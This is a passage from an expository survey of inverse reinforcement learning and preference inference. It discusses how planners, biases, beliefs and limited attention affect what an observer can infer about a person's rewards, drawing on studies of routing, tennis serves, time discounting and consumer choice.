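The table assumes that the observer has the right version of noisy rationality. According to Rawat and Rust, *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) similarly found that predictions about behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the identifying assumptions, but that important classes of predictions are not.

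### What success in practice shows

The Google Maps study is the best evidence that these methods work at scale. Barnes and colleagues (2024) found their better routes using a reward function with 360 million parameters, which reflected how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. According to Rawat and Rust, this is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

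Finding routes is a favourable case, because taking a road reliably leads to the other end of it. Potential shaping adds a reward when a driver reaches a junction and subtracts the same amount when the driver leaves. Without discounting, these changes cancel except at the start and the destination, which all the routes share. Every reward function in the shaping family therefore ranks the routes in the same order, and Google could recommend good ones without knowing which function was correct. Closing a road removes some routes but doesn't change the order of the rest. Similarly, Rawat and Rust say that a study of taxis in Shanghai succeeded because outcomes on the road network were certain and the researchers wanted to match observed trips, not to predict behaviour under new conditions.

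Good recommendations also don't show that the reward captures what drivers want. A driver may avoid the motorway because she dislikes it or because she wrongly thinks it is slow. Either way, if the method assumes her beliefs are correct, it will infer that she dislikes the motorway, and she may be happy with the route it recommends.

Field experiments are a harder test because the model has to predict behaviour it wasn't fitted to. Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated a model on families in Mexico who had not received a school subsidy, and it accurately predicted how behaviour changed among families who had. This is good evidence for the model as a whole. But a subsidy adds a known sum to the reward for attending school, and if nothing else about the environment changes, the reward functions in a shaping family still predict the same behaviour as each other after that sum is added to each. So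 success in this kind of experiment doesn't show which reward function in the family is correct.

An assistant also has to know whether the noise comes from mistakes or from good reasons that the observer can't see. The student rests on 27 per cent of evenings, although writing is better by 1 on average. If those evenings are mistakes, the student averages 0.73 more than they would by always resting, and an assistant that made them write every time would raise this to 1. If they rest for good reasons, they already average 1.31 more, and the same assistant would lower this to 1. Kang's proof implies that the student's choices are identical in the two cases if a student who makes mistakes plans ahead with the economists' formula. The observer could therefore know $w$ and $g$ exactly and still not know whether the assistant should intervene.

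## Learning the planner from many tasks

Noisy rationality is a formula that the observer chooses before seeing any of the person's behaviour. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner from behaviour, along with the reward. Theorem 1 implies that this fails without further assumptions, so they looked for the weakest assumptions that might make it work.

### What each assumption excludes

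Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. The observer watches the person do many tasks, each with its own environment and reward function, and must explain the behaviour in all of them with one planner. This assumption alone excludes very little, because one planner can still assign a different policy to each environment. They therefore also keep the planner simple. A simple planner that ignores the reward must predict where the person will go from the layout alone, so it fails when the person behaves differently in two tasks with the same layout.

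The greedy pair and the sign reversal still fit the behaviour when the observer sees many tasks. Suppose someone crosses a grid of squares to reach a prize. A greedy planner that looks one step ahead reproduces the route if the reward rises with every square along the way, and the observer can construct such a reward by giving each square its long-run value. The observer can do this in every task, so the same greedy planner fits them all. A planner that minimises reward also fits every task if the observer reverses the sign of every reward function.

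Shah and colleagues exclude these pairs by adding one of two further assumptions. One is that the person is close to optimal. This rules out the planner that minimises reward and also the greedy planner, because looking only one step ahead is a poor way to find most prizes. The assumption would still allow a reward function that rewards whatever the person did. The experiments avoid this by further restricting the reward function, so that it depends on the square and not on the action.

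Alternatively, the observer may know the reward in some of the tasks. Given the true reward, a minimising planner predicts that the person will head for the worst square on the grid, and a greedy one predicts nothing useful until the person is next to the prize, so the observer can reject both. But the observer can't reject a planner that maximises the known rewards and minimises all the others, because it fits all the observed behaviour. The only argument against it is that it's more complicated than a planner that always maximises. Simplicity seems a better guide here than in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, because the known rewards have already ruled out the planner that always minimises a sign-reversed reward, which was as simple as the true explanation.

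### Two algorithms

Shah and colleagues represent the planner with a neural network, $f_\theta(w,r)$, which takes a map of the environment, $w$, and a map of the rewards, $r$, and gives the probability of each action in each square. Its design follows value iteration, the standard way of computing long-run values, which starts from the rewards and repeatedly updates each square's value using those of its neighbours. The network can perform up to ten rounds of updates, but it learns the update rule from data, so it can also learn a biased rule.

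Training reduces the mismatch between the network's output and the observed policies $\pi_i$:

$$L(\theta,r_1,\dots,r_n)=-\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\ln f_\theta(w_i,r_i)(a\mid s).$$

This is small when the network gives a high probability to what the person did. Training can lower it by adjusting the weights $\theta$, the rewards, or both.

Algorithm 1 uses known rewards:

1. Hold the known rewards fixed and adjust the weights until the network reproduces the person's policies in those tasks.
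2. Freeze the weights and adjust the unknown rewards until the network reproduces the policies in the remaining tasks.

Algorithm 2 assumes near-optimality:

1. Generate random environments and rewards, and compute what an optimal agent would do in them.
2. Train the network to imitate that agent.
3. Freeze the weights and infer a first set of rewards from the person's policies.
4. Adjust the weights and the rewards together, starting from those values.

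The second algorithm uses the assumption of near-optimality only to set its starting point. Nothing in the last step keeps the planner close to optimal behaviour, so the method relies on training to find a good fit near that starting point.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on twelve simulated demonstrators, whose true rewards they knew. There were six types, each with a noisy version. One type was optimal. Two discounted the future hyperbolically; one of these didn't anticipate that its preferences would change, and the other planned around the change. A fourth was short-sighted. Of the last two, one overestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely result, and the other underestimated it.

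Each demonstrator worked on random 14-by-14 grids with walls, seven squares with non-zero rewards and a chance of slipping sideways. The observer saw 8,000 policies. For Algorithm 1, it also knew the rewards behind 7,000 of them and had to infer the other 1,000.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a noisily rational agent, then inferred rewards without adapting the planner further. All the methods therefore used the same kind of approximate planner. The score is the true reward an agent earns by planning optimally for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum it could have earned.

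| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 87 | 47 | 67.0 |
| Assume noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 87 | 92 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 (joint training from an optimal planner) | 87 | 86 | 86.4 |
| Joint training without that start | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |

On average, both algorithms beat the two fixed assumptions, but mostly because they adapted to the noise. An observer who knew only which demonstrators were noisy, and assumed noisy rationality for those and optimality for the rest, would have averaged 85.7 per cent, less than one point below Algorithm 2. For the five biased demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality averaged 86.4 per cent, Algorithm 1 averaged 86.5 and Algorithm 2 averaged 86.6, so learning the bias barely helped.

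The score itself may be part of the reason. Shah and colleagues suggest that if a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes optimality can work out where it is, and that an agent that goes there and stays will score nearly as high as possible. The score is therefore not a sensitive test of how the inferred reward weighs one goal against another.

Algorithm 1 helped most clearly with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, scoring 98.5 and 98.8 per cent, while assuming noisy rationality gave 77.3 and 74.5. Algorithm 2 scored only 75.8 and 77.0, so the gain seems to have come from the known rewards. But on the noisy overconfident demonstrator, Algorithm 1 scored 79.2 per cent, below the 84.1 from assuming noisy rationality.

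### A worthless reward that predicts well

Joint training without the optimal start recovered almost nothing about the reward. An agent could earn 0 per cent by standing on an empty square, and this method's rewards earned 2.6. Yet it was good at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues kept the rewards the same, moved the walls and compared each method's predictions with what the demonstrator did on the new grids. For the optimal demonstrator, the results were:

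| Method | Reward earned (%) | Actions predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training from an optimal planner | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Joint training without that start | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planner, no learning of the planner | 98.1 | 25.7 |

The version without the start also predicted better than Algorithm 2 for each of the other eleven demonstrators.

This can happen because, as in the relabelling argument, training can settle on a relabelled reward $g(R)$ and a planner that undoes $g$, which together still predict well. But Shah and colleagues computed the score by giving the learned reward to an ordinary optimal planner, which has no step for undoing $g$. Moving the walls didn't expose the problem, because the same relabelling works on every grid.

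The scores were near zero and varied little between runs, which suggests a more arbitrary relabelling than an exact sign reversal. An exact reversal would have sent the optimal planner to the worst squares and produced large negative scores. The average was also 2.6 for all twelve demonstrators, as one might expect if the inferred rewards depended more on the network's initial weights than on the demonstrators' behaviour.

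The exact planner had the opposite result, with a nearly perfect reward but poor predictions. Many squares have several equally good actions, which makes high accuracy difficult for any method but doesn't explain such a large gap between the methods. Choosing among the three by their predictions would have selected the one with the worst reward.

### The cost of an approximate planner

The exact planner computes long-run values directly, using a smoothed maximum so that the observer can still infer rewards by gradient descent. Shah and colleagues compare its 98.1 per cent on the optimal demonstrator with 86.9 for Algorithm 1 and 86.2 for Algorithm 2. The last figure appears to be a mistake, because in their full results 86.2 is the score for a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards. Algorithm 2 adjusts both together and scored 88.5. The correction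 narrows its gap from the exact planner from about 12 points to about 10, which hardly affects their argument.

They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner averaged 95 per cent on the five biased ones, even though it made no allowance for bias, while each algorithm averaged 87. But on the six noisy demonstrators it averaged only 48, far below both algorithms. An exact planner that allowed for noise would presumably have done much better, but the results don't include one.

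These early results come from toy grids, and the loss from approximate planning should shrink as networks improve. More accurate networks wouldn't fix joint training that doesn't start from an optimal planner, because it would still make too few assumptions.

### Later work on learned planners

Like Algorithm 1, Schwarzer and colleagues' 2025 method learned from tasks with known rewards. Other researchers have kept the reward unknown and let the planner vary in only a few respects. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assuming that people look a limited number of steps ahead and that the number depends on the situation. They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars in a driving game.

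Their method trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps (2, 3, 5 or 10 for the pedestrians) and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. A second network, the router, sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation. On episodes held out from training, the method predicted 64.7 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8 per cent of the drivers'. Standard adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind the crawling ant, predicted 54.9 and 62.9 per cent. Measures based on the inferred depth of planning also correlated with people's self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity, which is some evidence that the router detects real differences in how people plan.

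It is weaker evidence about the reward. Shah and colleagues had already found that better predictions can accompany a much worse reward, and with real people nobody knows the true reward to check against. The games kept score, but a participant may have cared about other things too. The standard version of the method also learns the reward first, giving every depth equal weight, and only then fits the router, so what it learns about a person's foresight can't correct the reward. Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that training the reward and router together imitated people less well.

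Another approach is to estimate both parts and report how uncertain the division between them is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to language models. It starts with one prior over preferences, $\theta$, and another over behavioural parameters, $\psi$, which include lapses, a tendency to repeat choices, and a mixture of one-step and full-horizon planning. It then averages over the behavioural parameters:

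$$P(\theta\mid\text{data})=\int P(\theta,\psi\mid\text{data})\,d\psi.$$

Uncertainty about the planner therefore carries over into the estimate of the preferences. But where a change in bias exactly offsets a change in preference, the priors determine the answer. Suppose the observer believes that the student with the late paper underestimates work by two weeks, give or take one, and has no prior opinion about the target date. If the paper arrives a week late, the observer infers that the student was aiming to finish a week early, give or take a week.

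People may also change how they plan. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning people's suboptimality assume a fixed policy, and studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning. A student who misses one deadline might start the next paper earlier. An observer who assumed the same planner for both papers would have to conclude that the student wanted something different the second time.

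### Tennis players who want to win

Algorithm 1 needs tasks in which the observer knows what people want, and professional sport may be the best source of them. Rawat and Rust give the example of tennis, where it seems reasonable to assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, the observer can infer something about the server's beliefs from the serves.

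A tennis server can aim to the receiver's left, right or body, and needs to know how likely each serve is to land in and win the point. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) estimated these probabilities from records of real matches. They then worked out what servers would have to believe for their choices to make sense. This required assumptions about the rest of the planner, so they tried models in which servers think about only the current serve, the current point, or the whole service game. They also had to restrict the beliefs, using 32 parameters to cover 324 combinations of score and recent serves.

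The players' choices were far from optimal. Nadal won 71 per cent of his service games against Djokovic, and better choices of direction would have raised this to about 92 per cent if Djokovic had not adapted. Small errors have a large effect under the scoring rules, because a server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins about 62 per cent of games instead of 50.

The full-foresight model could usually explain the serves only by treating the servers as too pessimistic. For Murray serving to Djokovic, it implied that he would win 58 per cent of his service games, when he won 72 per cent. Among ten pairings of elite players, the full-foresight model fitted best in one, and one of the two short-sighted models did in seven. In the other two, a purely descriptive model fitted better than all three. But short-sightedness only slightly reduced the players' chances of winning. With correct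 beliefs, Nadal would have won about 92 per cent of his service games even by thinking one point at a time. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute the losses mainly to false beliefs.

This diagnosis depends on the assumed reward. Someone who plans only to the end of the point serves the same way as someone with perfect foresight who cares only about winning points. A player who avoids serving in one direction to spare a sore shoulder would look like a player who underrates that direction. Given the money at stake, a mistake seems more likely, but the serves alone can't establish this. The estimates of the players' beliefs must fit both their choice of serves and the results of the points, so they are a compromise between the beliefs that would best explain the choices and what happened.

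Even when the reward is known, behaviour may not reveal every part of the planner. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers with known rewards and a tendency to overlook certain objects. They estimated a bias towards ignoring traffic cones more accurately than one towards ignoring parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that the drivers tended to attend to parked cars despite the bias, so the bias had less effect on their behaviour.

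The tennis study corresponds to the first step of Algorithm 1. To infer an unknown reward, the observer would then have to apply the planner to another task, and a false belief about Djokovic's return of serve does not help explain why a student turns in a paper late. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use different rules of thumb for each. An observer can be most confident of the reward in games and sports, but the biases found there may not be the ones that matter in tasks where the reward is uncertain.

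## Assuming known biases about time and belief

Psychologists and economists have described many of the mistakes people make, so an observer doesn't have to learn the planner from scratch. The observer can take the form of a mistake from this research, then infer both its size and the reward from the person's behaviour. Mistakes about time are a good place to start because two simple choices can reveal them.

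### A hundred dollars now or 110 tomorrow

Suppose a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, the person switches to the 100 dollars. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses these amounts to illustrate time-inconsistency, which means making plans and later abandoning them.

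Ordinary discounting multiplies a reward by the same factor, $d$, for each day of delay. It can't explain both choices, because the first requires $d$ to be below 0.909 and the second requires it to be above. Present-bias discounting adds a second factor, $b$, which applies once to every reward that doesn't come immediately. If the value of money is proportional to the amount, the two choices imply

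$$100>b\,d\cdot110,\qquad b\,d^{30}\cdot100<b\,d^{31}\cdot110.$$

The first gives $bd<0.909$. In the second, $b$ cancels, leaving $d>0.909$. Together they show that $b$ is below 1, so the person is biased towards the present, but they barely constrain the size of the bias, since $b$ could be 0.5 or 0.99.

The observer can measure it by varying the amounts until the person is indifferent. Suppose the person is indifferent between 100 dollars now and 125 tomorrow, and between 100 dollars in 30 days and 101 in 31. Then $bd=0.8$ and $d$ is about 0.99, so $b$ is about 0.81. The observer can now correct for the bias when inferring other rewards. If the person is indifferent between a concert tonight and 50 dollars tomorrow, the concert is worth 40 dollars to them. An observer who ignored the present bias and used $d$ alone would estimate nearly 50.

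The size of the bias depends on how value is assumed to rise with the amount of money. If value rose with the square root of the amount, $b$ would be about 0.90. But $b$ would be below 1 for anyone who prefers more money to less.

The person might instead have a particular reason to want money today, such as rent due tonight. Someone who doesn't discount at all, but for whom being paid today is worth an extra 15 dollars, makes the same two choices. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that rewards do not depend on the date. The inference about the planner therefore relies on an assumption about what the person wants.

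Watching the person on day 30 tests part of this assumption. A consistent planner who wanted money on that particular date would already have chosen the 100 dollars a month earlier, so a preference for certain dates can't explain the switch. But a preference for immediate payment, whatever the date, fits all of the person's choices, and so does distrust. A person who thinks that any promised payment has a one in five chance of never arriving will multiply every delayed reward by 0.8, exactly as if $b$ were 0.8. They aren't biased if they are right about the risk.

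### Whether people foresee their own impatience

Knowing how a person discounts doesn't determine how they plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit, which arrives one step after the exercise, has a reward of $30$. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward $t$ steps away by $1+t$. Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$, which is better than staying away. Once they have joined, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so they would rather go home.

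A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person expects to stick to it, so they join and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. If the observer knows the two costs but not the benefit, the same behaviour implies different things about it:

| What the person does | Benefit if resolute | Benefit if naive | Benefit if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
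| Never joins | Below 27 | Below 27 | Below 32 |
| Joins but never exercises | Not possible | Between 27 and 32 | Not possible |
| Joins and exercises | Above 27 | Above 32 | Above 32 |

Someone who didn't discount would join and exercise for any benefit above 17. If a sophisticated person stayed away, an observer who assumed they didn't discount would conclude that exercise was worth less than 17 to them, when it could be worth 31.

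### Doughnuts and human judges

Evans and colleagues made an early attempt to infer biases, beliefs and preferences together. In their simulated town, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. She probably didn't set out for doughnuts, because she had passed up an identical shop closer to her starting point. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the temptation. Alice seems to be a naive planner, who prefers the café but doesn't foresee that she will be tempted, while Beth seems to be a sophisticated planner, who does foresee it.

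The method starts with a prior over the rewards from each restaurant, the person's beliefs about which are open, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or consistent. It then computes how probable each combination is, given the person's route. Each restaurant provides one reward on arrival and another a step later, so doughnuts can tempt Alice when she is near them without being better overall. If Alice is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts on the way.

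Evans and colleagues had no true rewards to check their model against, so they compared its inferences with people's judgements. In one experiment, an agent ate twice at the doughnut chain and once at the café, after taking Beth's detour. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, while a model without time-inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54 per cent) thought the agent preferred the café. This is weak evidence that the model matches people's judgements, because the reported margin of error of 7 points includes an even split, and the usual formula gives a margin of about 14 points. The result does suggest that many people don't assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

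In another experiment, 120 people had already seen the agent choose the café and knew that the agent was well informed about the town. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Two smaller groups without this background more often suggested ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open. The model's top three explanations matched theirs. But people may misjudge each other's motives, and Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority.

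### How much ordinary choices reveal about patience

Most behaviour doesn't include a simple pair of choices between sums of money, so it may not reveal how people discount future rewards. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that, even for people with no bias, some set of rewards fits the choices perfectly whatever discount factor the observer assumes. The behaviour of a far-sighted person therefore also fits someone who ignores the future and enjoys each step for its own sake.

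The student with the nearly complete paper illustrates the problem. Comparing an easier and a harder paper showed that writing was worth −3 and finishing was worth 5, but only because the calculation ignored overnight discounting. With a discount factor $d$, the two equations become

$$w+0.8\,d\,g=1,\qquad w+0.4\,d\,g=-1.$$

These still give $w=-3$, but now they determine only the product $dg=5$. For example, the student may count tomorrow in full and value finishing at 5, or count it at half and value finishing at 10.

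The observer still can't determine $d$ by watching a second student who wants exactly the same things but has a different discount factor. Comparing the two can show, for example, that one counts tomorrow twice as much as the other, but not whether their factors are 1 and 0.5 or 0.6 and 0.3. The observer could work out either student's $d$ by seeing how that student responds to the same reward after one night and after two, provided the delay didn't change the reward itself.

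Economists who don't want to fix the discount factor in advance look for two situations that offer the same immediate reward but different futures, and attribute any difference in behaviour to concern for the future. A well-known case is American prescription drug insurance. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) describes data in which patients paid 25 per cent of the cost of their drugs until their total spending for the year reached 2,510 dollars, and then the full cost up to 5,726 dollars. Patients who ignored the future would cut back only after reaching 2,510 dollars, while those who planned ahead would start to economise as they approached it.

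Abbring and Daljord prove that one such restriction usually narrows the discount factor to a finite number of values, but not always to one, even when the observer also has an anchor action. In their example, factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices, even though a reward three periods away keeps 4 per cent of its value under the first and 86 per cent under the second. The ambiguity arises because a person may respond modestly to a change in the future if they care little about a large difference or care a lot about a small one, and the size of the difference itself depends on the discount factor. The ambiguity disappears in some simpler problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity permanently.

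Present bias adds another unknown. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) shows that any combination of $b$ and $d$ also fits the choices if rewards are unrestricted. Two restrictions of the kind used for drug insurance leave a finite number of combinations, assuming that people foresee their own bias. Even when only one combination fits, limited data give a good estimate of the product $bd$ but poor estimates of $b$ and $d$ separately, because the two affect behaviour in nearly the same way.

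Abbring and colleagues therefore recommend looking for preference reversals, as experimenters do. In the money example, moving both payments into the future removes $b$ from the comparison, so the observer can measure $d$ alone. They also suggest looking at people who pay to restrict their own future choices, for instance by locking away their savings. Such people seem to expect temptation, which is evidence that they have the bias and foresee its effects.

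### Correcting a bias the observer knows exactly

Even exact knowledge of the discounting may not show an assistant how to help. Take a student who rests on 73 per cent of evenings, although writing would finish the paper 80 per cent of the time. The observer knows that this student counts tomorrow at half its value, so

$$w+0.8\times0.5\,g=-1.$$

The student may mildly dislike writing and not care about finishing ($w=-1$, $g=0$). Or they may hate writing and badly want to finish ($w=-5$, $g=10$). If they gave tomorrow its full weight, the first student would still prefer resting, by 1, but the second would prefer writing, by 3. An assistant meant to undo the bias should leave the first student alone and encourage the second, but it can't tell them apart by their behaviour, which is identical.

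Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is nearly universal in environments where every episode eventually ends. In almost any such environment, for any true reward and a noisily rational person of any of the three types, another reward produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy for someone who discounts the next step differently. This happens because of a version of potential shaping that fits the person's own discounting, which is harmless until the observer wants to correct that discounting.

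The concert example avoided this problem because the observer assumed the value of money was known and didn't change with the date. Observing behaviour in a new environment can also help. If writing finished the paper only 40 per cent of the time, the student who doesn't care about finishing would still rest on 73 per cent of evenings, and the other student would rest on 95 per cent.

### A false belief or an odd desire

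The distrustful person in the money example behaved like someone with present bias because of what they believed. Evans and colleagues give another such case, in which a noodle shop on Beth's long route is closed. She may have taken that route to avoid doughnuts, or to get noodles because she didn't know the shop was closed. Her route suggests that she loves noodles if she was confident the shop was open, but it reveals nothing about how much she likes them if she knew it was closed.

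The ambiguity has a simple mathematical form. Let $p(s)$ be the probability a person gives to each state of the world, and suppose they choose the action with the highest expected reward. For any other belief $p'$ that doesn't rule out a state they consider possible,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,R(s,a)=\sum_s p'(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}\,R(s,a)\right].$$

The belief $p'$, together with the reward in the brackets, therefore produces the same choices as the original pair.

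Suppose a man carries an umbrella when the true chance of rain is 20 per cent. If he knows the chance, and the umbrella is worth 8 to him in the rain and −1 in the dry, his expected gain is $0.2\times8-0.8\times1=0.8$. His expected gain is also 0.8 if he believes the chance is 50 per cent and the umbrella is worth 3.2 in the rain and −1.6 in the dry. Under the first explanation he is well informed and hates getting wet, while under the second he is too pessimistic and would want to see the forecast. If he always takes the action he expects to be best, watching him respond to new evidence doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the evidence multiplies the odds of rain by the same factor in both and the rescaled rewards still compensate. If he were noisily rational, an observer could infer how much the umbrella mattered to him from his mistakes on days when he knew it was raining,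 but only if his $\beta$ were the same whatever the weather.

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. The usual solution is to assume that some prize, such as a dollar, is worth the same in every state, and to infer beliefs from bets. If the man will pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, the observer infers that he thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent. But if a dollar is worth twice as much to him in the rain, because he needs a taxi, he will pay up to 33 cents while still thinking the chance is 20 per cent, and the observer will overestimate his belief. The observer can infer the belief only by assuming that the value of the dollar doesn't depend on the weather, just as the earlier example required assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the date.

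Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations. Magnac and Thesmar note that people could form correct beliefs by watching others in the same position, if the hidden reasons for their choices don't persist over time. The tennis study did the opposite, assuming that the reward was winning and inferring beliefs from that. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) also tried to allow for mistaken beliefs, by inferring how people think their actions affect the world.

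### Predicting choices in a new setting

An agent's beliefs can remain hidden even if the observer knows its reward and the agent is highly competent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems that always choose what they expect to be best and correctly predict the effects of every decision in a familiar setting. The observer sees a system's decisions and their results, and wants to predict what it will do in other settings.

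In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of its usual patients, 40 per cent have good blood pressure. A works for all of them and B for half, and each treatment works for a third of the other patients. The system therefore prefers A. Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. One model of the world that fits all the previous results predicts that A will work for 80 per cent of patients and B for 20 per cent. Another, which fits equally well, predicts 40 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so they can't predict its choice.

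The two models differ on the 60 per cent of patients who used to have poor blood pressure, because nobody has seen how these patients respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is good. In the worst case for A, it helps none of them and B helps them all. A then works only for the 40 per cent whose blood pressure was good from the start, while B works for half of that group plus the other 60 per cent, or 80 per cent in total. If 80 per cent of patients had started with good blood pressure, A would have worked for at least 80 per cent and B for at most 60, and the observer could have predicted that the system would choose A. With these success rates, the prediction is safe when more than two-thirds of patients start with good blood pressure.

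Bellot and colleagues prove an exact general condition for when an observer can rule out a decision in this way. They show that a system's behaviour is sometimes enough to determine what it will do in a new setting. For a person, the range of possible choices can only be wider, since people may also be wrong about familiar situations and the observer has to infer the reward as well.

### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

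A bias can make the reward easier to infer if the observer models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate a driver who has to merge with other traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two cars whether they care a little or a lot about speed, so the observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver merges if they care little about speed but goes off the road to overtake the car in front if they care a lot, so an observer who knows the driver is short-sighted can learn something about the reward.

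The simulation used four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer typically gave the true one a final probability of 25 per cent, no better than guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, this rose to 50 per cent. A different inference method produced a similar pattern. On a scale where 1 means that the relative weights in the inferred reward are exactly right, it scored 0.999 for the three-step planner and 0.35 for the seven-step planner. The practical benefit was smaller, as driving according to the inferred rewards gave normalised returns of 0.94 and 0.86 respectively.

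Behaviour is informative only if different rewards lead to different actions, and optimal planning can lead to the same action under many rewards. In the gym example, a person who doesn't discount and goes to the gym reveals only that the benefit is above 17, while a naive person who joins and never exercises reveals that it is between 27 and 32.

Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including noise, using simulated people in random environments with 64 possible rewards. For seven of them, at least one strength of the bias made inference more accurate than it was for a perfectly rational person, once the observer had seen enough behaviour. Optimism helped most. But many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that irrational people are generally easier to understand.

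The observer has to know the bias precisely to benefit fully, but knowing only the kind of bias still helps. Treating a biased person as merely noisy can seriously harm the inference. In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength inferred the reward more accurately than one who assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer who knew that the person was short-sighted but confused steep discounting with planning a fixed number of steps ahead.

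## Assuming limited attention and framing effects

Someone who books a hotel from the first page of search results may never have seen the one they would have liked best. To infer their tastes, an observer must account for which hotels they noticed, but will rarely have an exact model of this. Economists have found that rough assumptions about attention, or about the direction in which a default option biases choices, can be enough to infer some of people's preferences.

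### What a disappearing option reveals

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) assumes that people pick the best option they notice. The observer knows the available options and the person's choice, but not which options the person noticed. Without a further assumption, the observer learns nothing about the person's preferences, because the person may have noticed only the option they picked and would then have picked it whatever their preferences were.

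The further assumption is that removing an unnoticed option doesn't change what the person notices. If $\Gamma(S)$ is the set of options they notice when $S$ is available, then

$$\Gamma(S\setminus\{y\})=\Gamma(S)\quad\text{whenever } y\notin\Gamma(S).$$

This is true of people who consider only the three cheapest suppliers, or only the first page of results. It is also true of people who decide sensibly which options to inspect, unless they learn something from the range of options itself. It could fail in a cluttered shop, where removing a product that a customer has overlooked might make another easier to spot.

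Suppose a shopper picks laptop X from a display of X, Y and Z, but picks Z once Y has sold out. If the shopper hadn't noticed Y the first time, its selling out wouldn't have changed which laptops they noticed, and they would have picked X again. So they noticed Y and still picked X, which means they prefer X to Y. The observer can't tell where Z ranks, because the shopper may like Z best and have overlooked it at first, or like it least and have overlooked X the second time.

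Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the observer can learn nothing beyond inferences of this kind and the chains they form (if X beats Y and Y beats W, then X beats W). Any ranking that agrees with all of these inferences fits all the behaviour if we suppose that the person notices only the option they pick and the options ranked below it. Their choice is then the best option they notice, as the theory requires. Any option they overlook ranks above their choice. Removing it can't change the choice, because a change would have shown that the choice ranks above the overlooked option. What they notice therefore stays the same too, which the theory also requires.

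The observer can infer the shopper's preferences only because the shopper's choices are inconsistent. If removing a rejected option never changes a person's choice, the observer learns nothing about their preferences, since the person may have considered every option or only the one they picked. If the person could be assumed to always notice at least two options, the observer could recover their whole ranking from choices between pairs, because the person would notice both options in each pair.

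A person's choices can also show that the theory is false. If some choices imply that X is better than Y and others imply that Y is better than X, the person either doesn't pick the best option they notice or doesn't notice options the way the theory assumes.

### A rule that never overrules a choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge what is good for people without a theory of how they choose. Roughly, their rule ranks one option above another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle, and no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

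Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket where this rule gets a customer's preference backwards. In a version with breakfast cereals, the customer likes granola best, then muesli, then bran, then oats, but she only visits the first aisle, which holds two products. Oats and bran always go there when they are in stock. Muesli and oats come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and granola goes in the first aisle only if there is space left.

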